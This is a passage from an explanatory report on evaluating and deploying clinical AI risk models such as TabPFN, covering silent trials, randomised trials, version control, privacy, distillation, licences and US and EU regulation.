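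Patients who received benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause delirium, had a lower median daily dose in the later period (0.93 against 1.60 in diazepam equivalents). But the share of patients receiving them rose from 21% to 45%, and the median stay grew from 6.8 to 13.1 days. Spreading the same total dose over the longer stay would by itself reduce the daily dose from 1.60 to about 0.83. This estimate is rough because it uses medians, but it means the lower daily dose may not reflect better prescribing. Friedman and colleagues attribute the longer stays to sicker patients and say that their data cannot definitively test their explanation for the drug use.

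*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, November 2026) summarised a follow-up in *JAMA Network Open*. Mount Sinai ran the model live at Mount Sinai Morningside, a second hospital in its group, without retraining it. The AUC was 0.91. The monthly detection rate rose from 9.2% to 19.6%, and 25.9% of flagged patients had delirium. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

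Yesil worries that three false alarms for every true case will exhaust the staff. Whether they do depends on what the staff would do without the alerts. The team needed about 11 assessments to find one patient with delirium at the earlier detection rate, and about five at the later rate. For a short assessment that carries no risk, this is an improvement. The same share of false alarms would be much more serious if each alert led to a sedative or a scan. As at the first hospital, the reliability of the AUC of 0.91 depends on how the researchers counted patients without an assessment.

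Alerts that trigger a fixed response may have more effect. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that called the rapid response team automatically when a patient's score was high. The team came more often, and fewer inpatients died. This is an association, so other changes in the hospital could explain some or all of the fall in deaths. Still, the automatic call removes one of the usual reasons alerts fail, which is that staff overlook them.

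### Silent running

A hospital can first run a model in a silent trial, storing its predictions on live data without showing them to anyone. The children's intensive care model ran this way. Unlike a test on data that have already been collected, a silent trial can show whether the data arrive in time, how often the connection fails and how many alerts staff would get per shift.

A silent trial is also the best time to measure calibration, because the predictions cannot yet influence treatment. In the example of the frail patients, it would have shown that the model predicted a 90% risk when the actual risk was 50%. Once doctors began to act on the model, the hospital could no longer have measured this error. The hospital should keep the results of the silent trial as a baseline.

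A silent trial has to run long enough to reach the recommended minimum of 100 events for estimating the calibration intercept and slope. With 15 ventilation failures a year, the North Midlands trust alone would need almost seven years. To finish sooner, several hospitals would have to pool their patients and then check whether the model's errors differ between hospitals.

A silent trial hides the model's alerts from staff, so it cannot measure how they would respond. Once staff can see the alerts, they may distrust a correct one or follow a wrong one.

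### Early use under DECIDE-AI

The next step is to let a small number of clinicians use the model under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers how to report such studies. It complements TRIPOD+AI by covering the period when a system first affects real decisions. Reports should describe who used the system and what training they had, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed or rejected its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

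For NIVPredict, such a study might record the doctor's estimate before showing the model's, then note whether the doctor changed the plan. If the two estimates agree for 50 of 57 patients, the model can have changed the decision for at most seven, however good its AUC. The study could also track how often the measurements were ready at two hours and how long a nurse spent typing them in.

These studies are small and usually have no control group. They can reveal that a screen is confusing, or that doctors read a confidence score as a risk of death. But they can't show that the model helps patients live longer, because an improvement after a hospital starts using it may be due to extra attention, a new consultant or a milder winter.

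### Randomised trials

A randomised impact trial randomly assigns whether a patient's doctors see the model's predictions, so the two groups differ on average only in the use of the model. If the model causes deaths by prompting doctors to give up on patients, there will be more deaths in the group that uses it, however well calibrated it is.

The choice of outcome needs care. In a ventilation trial, "failure of the mask" would be a poor one, because a tool that works by prompting earlier intubation will increase it. Death is a better outcome, but it takes many patients. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

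n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group, or 5,200 in all, to detect a reduction in deaths from 20% to 17% with the tool. A hospital with 57 suitable patients a year would take about 90 years to enrol that many, and 30 such hospitals together would take about three.

There is a further complication. A doctor who sees predictions for some patients may learn from them and treat the others differently, which hides the effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals. But patients in one hospital resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 175 patients per hospital and an intraclass correlation of 0.01 (1% of the variation in outcome lies between hospitals), the trial needs

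1 + (175 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.7

times as many patients. This helps to explain why such trials are rare, and why a team with a promising AUC may prefer to publish another validation.

Trials that tie a risk score to a specific action are feasible. ISRCTN's *Standard versus accelerated weaning from non-invasive ventilation* registers a randomised trial in patients with chronic lung disease. A conventional risk score, the NIV outcomes score, rather than a foundation model, determines how fast staff take patients off the mask. A similar design would suit NIVPredict better than letting each doctor choose a threshold. The protocol might require a senior review within 30 minutes for every patient above a stated risk. If deaths did not fall, the researchers could then check whether the reviews had taken place. Without such a rule, they could not tell whether the predictions were useless or staff had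 ignored them.

A successful trial supports using a model only in the version tested, with the same threshold and the same response, in hospitals with enough staff to carry out that response. As with external validation, the result no longer applies once a hospital replaces the patients in the model's context or installs the next release of the network.

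## Running the model in a hospital: versions, patient data, licences and regulation

Updating the TabPFN package can unintentionally change the model a hospital uses, so the same code can give the same patient a different risk. This happens because the basic Python command doesn't specify a model version and loads the installed package's default. The package's PyPI page, *TabPFN*, lists TabPFN-3.5 as the default in release 10.2.0 of 17 November 2026 and TabPFN-3 as the previous default. Releases 7.0.0 to 7.1.x loaded TabPFN-2.6. The R interface from tidymodels also uses the Python default unless the user sets a version. It stores the version with the fitted object, or "unknown" if it cannot determine the version.

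### What counts as the model

The predicted risk from a tabular foundation model depends on several parts that can change separately.

| Part | How it can change | What a study should record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new release, or another file under the same version name | File name and checksum |
| Software | A package update | Release number and checksum |
| Settings | A new default for temperature, column transformations or number of passes | Every setting, including the defaults, and the random seed |
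| Context | Somebody adds, removes or corrects patients | A dated, frozen copy and the rule for choosing patients |

A version name alone does not identify the weights. For TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs published nine weight files for classification, two of them identical, and seven for continuous outcomes. The weights alone do not fully identify the model either. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* added TabPFN-3 files that have the same weights as the standard ones and differ only in how the software transforms the columns beforehand.

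The package infers the model version from the file name, and treats a file whose name contains no version as TabPFN-2. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, is a safer way to identify the model because it changes if anyone alters the file.

Prior Labs keeps the implementation details of the hosted Plus and Thinking versions secret, so a study that uses either one can't follow the TRIPOD+AI recommendation to provide the full model.

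In clinical use, the hospital also needs a log of every prediction. Each entry should store the patient's data as the network received them, the predicted risk, the time, and identifiers for the four parts in the table. Staff can then reproduce the risk that the doctor saw if the patient later comes to harm.

### How soon a validated version is out of date

Prior Labs' *Models*, a page comparing the versions, gives these release dates:

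| Version | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2 | January 2025 | – |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 10 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | April 2026 | 5 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 4 |

Clinical studies take longer than the interval between model releases. The test of NIVPredict in North Midlands took almost a year to reach 57 patients, and Prior Labs released three new versions in the ten months after it ended. A validation published in a journal will therefore nearly always concern an old version. The documented limits of a version can also change. In its November 2025 report, Prior Labs described TabPFN-2.5 as built for up to 50,000 rows, but the company's current page lists 100,000 for the same version.

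A hospital doesn't have to upgrade its model, because old versions remain available under their original licences and the software works offline once the weights are on the hospital's computer. Keeping the version that passed validation is a sensible default. Better benchmark results are a weak reason to switch, because those benchmarks score predictions of yes-or-no outcomes by AUC, which doesn't measure calibration.

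If the hospital wants to change versions, staff first run the old and new versions on the same patients with the same context and count how many patients cross the treatment threshold. This check doesn't require outcome data. Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk and, of 2,000 patients, 60 move from below it to above it and 40 move the other way. The new version would change treatment for 100 patients, or 5%.

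The second check uses outcomes. Treating the 60 adds net benefit only if more than six of them had the event, and leaving the 40 untreated is right only if fewer than four of them did. Counts this small can easily be misleading, so the hospital still needs at least 100 events among patients outside the context to check the new version's calibration. The same two checks apply when only the context changes.

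### Patient records at every prediction

A hospital needs only the coefficients to use a fitted logistic regression, so statisticians can store the development data securely elsewhere. TabPFN, in ordinary use, needs the records of past patients each time it makes predictions, so the computer that runs it must have continuous access to identifiable or pseudonymised data. By default, the package also reprocesses all of these records at each request, so predicting for 100 patients one at a time takes almost 100 times as long as predicting for all of them together.

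The software can instead process the context once and keep the result in a cache. Prior Labs reduced this cache to about 7 GB for a million rows, for each of the passes that TabPFN-3 averages. The cache holds numbers computed from the records rather than the records themselves. But those numbers carry enough information to produce predictions, so a cautious hospital would protect a cache or a saved model as it protects patient data. It should not share either one as freely as a list of coefficients.

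Predictions can also reveal information about patients in the context. In the earlier asthma example, a patient in the context gets a predicted risk of 64% if they have asthma and 34% if they don't, while a similar person outside the context gets about 48%. Someone who knew a colleague's exact blood values could enter them in the hospital's web form and learn from the predicted risk whether the colleague was in the context and, if so, whether they had asthma.

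This attack works only if the attacker has the exact record and the network gives much weight to a single row. Patients with unusual values are the most exposed, because few others resemble them. Clinical studies report near-perfect AUCs for context patients, which suggests that the effect is real, but how often an attack would succeed against a large hospital context is unknown. Limiting queries and showing rounded risks would make the attack harder.

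Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists a "decoder attention readout" among the August additions. If a hospital uses it to explain a risk estimate by showing doctors which past patients influenced it, the explanation may also reveal those patients' records.

Keeping patient records separate from the model's weights makes it easier to remove a patient who withdraws consent. Once the hospital deletes the patient's row and rebuilds the cache, the patient no longer affects any prediction, whereas a fitted model would have to be fitted again. The hospital must also delete the row from backups and saved models. The smaller context is strictly a new version, although removing one patient from thousands will seldom change predictions much.

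### Local and hosted use

When the model runs locally, patient records stay in the hospital. The hospital must accept the licence to download the weights, but doing so sends no patient data to Prior Labs. The developers recommend a graphics card with about 8 GB of memory. Without one, TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to 5,000 context patients by default, but runs slowly.

The hosted service needs no special hardware, but the user has to upload the context. Prior Labs (2025) states in its acceptable use policy that a customer "may not upload any personal data within the meaning of the GDPR", the EU's data protection law. It repeats the ban in its *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in May. Removing names is usually not enough. If the hospital holds a key that links each row to a patient, the rows generally remain personal data, at least for the hospital. Read literally, these terms bar a European hospital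 from sending ordinary patient records to the standard service.

The January 2025 version of Prior Labs' *General Terms and Conditions* also gave the company the right to train its models on uploaded data and to change the software at any time. Those terms are no longer current, and a later set applied from May 2025 until 26 March 2026, so a hospital has to check both points in any contract it signs now.

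Prior Labs also sells installations on a customer's own machines or in a private cloud. These could let a hospital use the hosted versions without uploading patient data to Prior Labs, but the hospital would still need a written promise that the company will not change the model without notice.

### Distilling the network into a small fixed model

Another option is *distillation*, which uses the foundation model only during development. The foundation model (the "teacher") predicts risks for past patients, and developers train a smaller model (the "student") to reproduce those predictions. The student can be a set of decision trees that runs on an ordinary computer without a context.

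Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, tested this on 19 public health data sets of 299 to 9,105 patients each. They used six teachers, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, and four kinds of student: LightGBM, CatBoost, XGBoost and a small neural network.

The teacher would be overconfident about patients in its own context, which would bias the student's training targets. Tanna and colleagues call this problem "context leakage", though it doesn't involve a breach of privacy. To avoid it, they split the patients into five parts. For each part, they put the other four in the context and recorded the risks the teacher predicted for the patients left out. They then trained the student on these risks, and also trained the neural network on the actual outcomes.

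The table gives average results for TabPFN-2.6 and its students, with two ordinary models for comparison. The AUCs come from 16 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, and the ECE and Brier scores from 12 of them.

| Model | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.6 (teacher) | 0.870 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| LightGBM student | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.098 |
| Neural network student | 0.782 | 0.123 | 0.148 |
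| Ordinary LightGBM | 0.853 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| Logistic regression | 0.857 | 0.062 | 0.101 |

Tanna and colleagues emphasise that the LightGBM students retained about 99% of their teachers' AUC. This measure is flattering, because even random ranking would achieve 57% of TabPFN-2.6's AUC, and logistic regression, which had no teacher, achieves 98.5%. A more informative result is that the student kept about half of the teacher's 0.017 AUC advantage over ordinary LightGBM.

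The LightGBM student was much better calibrated than ordinary LightGBM, but no better than logistic regression. The ordinary models ran with fixed settings and with zeros in place of missing values, so careful tuning might have closed some of the gap. The neural network student was badly calibrated. Adjusting its temperature reduced the ECE to 0.074, which was still worse than unadjusted logistic regression.

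It is also unclear how much the students learned from the teacher. When Tanna and colleagues trained the neural network student on the actual outcomes alone, on five data sets, its AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.863, so distillation had made this student worse. They did not complete the same test for the tree students, so the LightGBM student's advantage may come partly from differences in training settings. Distillation also failed in at least one task with more than two outcomes, a three-class kidney disease data set on which TabPFN-2.5 had an AUC of 0.985 and its LightGBM student 0.749.

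They assessed fairness by measuring gaps between groups on eight data sets. With TabPFN-2.6 as teacher, the LightGBM student reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.145 to 0.131 and the equalised-odds gap from 0.144 to 0.125. The neural network student reduced the demographic parity gap further, to 0.108, but increased the equalised-odds gap to 0.162. With TabDPT as teacher, the LightGBM student also had a larger equalised-odds gap than its teacher. These figures do not measure whether the students' predicted risks were calibrated within each group.

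Speed was the clearest gain. The LightGBM students took about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 187 for the fastest teacher on a powerful graphics card. The difference matters for scoring millions of records, but hardly for a doctor who needs one patient's risk at the bedside. A hospital may care more that the student is a single file under 1 MB, needs no patient rows stored with it, and stays the same when TabPFN is updated.

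The student is a new model, however, and needs its own validation. It may also retain information about patients. Tanna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teacher's predicted probabilities passed on information about data that the teacher had memorised. Logistic regression performed almost as well in this study, so a hospital that wants a small, fixed and calibrated model should try that first.

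### What the licences allow

The code of the current TabPFN package is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the model weights are licensed separately. The version 2 weights are under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, with only an attribution requirement added. The weights for every later version have a non-commercial licence.

Prior Labs' *TABPFN-2.6 License v1.0* (2026) allows testing, evaluation and research "not tied to commercial gain, production deployment, or revenue generation". It excludes use "in direct or indirect interactions with end users or production systems", and it limits use of the model's predictions to "Non-Commercial Purposes". According to Prior Labs' summary, the TabPFN-3.5 licence also forbids commercial or production use of the model, its derivatives and its outputs.

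The licence therefore allows research on stored records. Routine use at the bedside is production use, so even a non-profit public hospital would need a commercial licence. This is an interpretation, since the licence does not mention hospitals, but the word "production" is hard to read any other way.

Some common steps before routine use probably need a commercial licence too. Prior Labs' guidance requires one for comparing products before a purchase and for testing in a production environment, which seems to include a silent trial on live hospital data. Without that licence, a hospital could publish a comparison of TabPFN-3.5 with a vendor's sepsis model but could not use the result to decide which to buy.

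The TabPFN-2.6 licence forbids hosting the model as an online service, paid or free. Several clinical teams have put risk calculators on the web, and anyone building one on TabPFN-2.6 would need Prior Labs' permission. The licence also forbids using the model to distil others for commercial use, so the student models in the study by Tanna and colleagues could not simply go into a commercial product if their teacher was TabPFN-2.6.

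A lawyer should also review two other clauses. The licence forbids use for "surveillance" without defining the term, which probably refers to watching people but might worry a hospital's infection surveillance team. Prior Labs can also end the licence at any time by giving notice, after which the user must delete all copies. A hospital that plans to keep a validated version for years should make sure its commercial contract guarantees its right to do so.

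### The rules in the United States

Software that predicts a patient's risk may be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports decisions by a health professional.
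- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that risk scores for a specific disease and software for time-critical decisions do not qualify for the exemption from medical device regulation. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation.

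How the conditions apply to a tabular foundation model is open to interpretation. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a risk estimate from TabPFN-3.5 depends on 220 million parameters and perhaps thousands of past patients. A list of the most influential patients might help a doctor review the estimate, but it could also be too long or too misleading to satisfy the condition. A prediction of ventilation failure, which doctors act on within hours, seems unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

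If the software is a device, its manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress wrote an exception into law in December 2022. The manufacturer can describe future changes in advance in a *predetermined change control plan* and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make those changes without a new submission. According to the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

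### The rules in the European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. These classes all require assessment by an outside *notified body*. Article 5(5) has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. Among other conditions, the hospital must have a quality management system, document the device, show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and not transfer the device to another legal entity.

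The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. A device made under the hospital exemption does not need this assessment, so on one reading it is outside this category. However, the Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

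The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should check the current consolidated text for the date.

Like the American plans, the AI Act allows planned changes. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment.

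### Adding new patients every month

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 patients in the context and adds 100 each month, ten of whom had the event. Neither the American provision on change plans nor the AI Act mentions context records. The safer interpretation is that each new context is a change to the device, because the same patient can get a different risk in March than in February even though the weights are the same. If the hospital bought the software as an approved product, changing the context outside the manufacturer's plan or instructions could make the hospital responsible for the modified device.

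A change plan for this hospital could keep the network and settings fixed, state which patients enter the context, and limit how far predictions may move. Before each update, the software would predict risk for the same reference patients with the old and new contexts and compare the results, which would catch gross errors. For example, if someone reversed the outcome codes for one month, 90 of that month's 100 new patients would appear to have had the event, and the event rate in the context would rise from 10% to 12.6%.

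Slow changes are harder to catch. If 12% of new patients have the event, one update raises the event rate in the context only from 10% to 10.06%, but after a year it is 10.6%. The hospital should also compare each new context with the one it originally validated. Switching to a future version of TabPFN would be difficult to include in such a plan, because nobody can describe a network before it exists.

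Monthly updates also leave too little time to validate each version. At ten events a month, the hospital needs ten months to collect 100, and by then it has changed the context many times. It can still predict each month's patients before adding them and pool the results, but this tests the updating procedure rather than the context now in use. With one update a year, the hospital would collect about 120 events on a single unchanged model, enough to estimate its calibration intercept and slope. It would also have one change a year to document instead of twelve.
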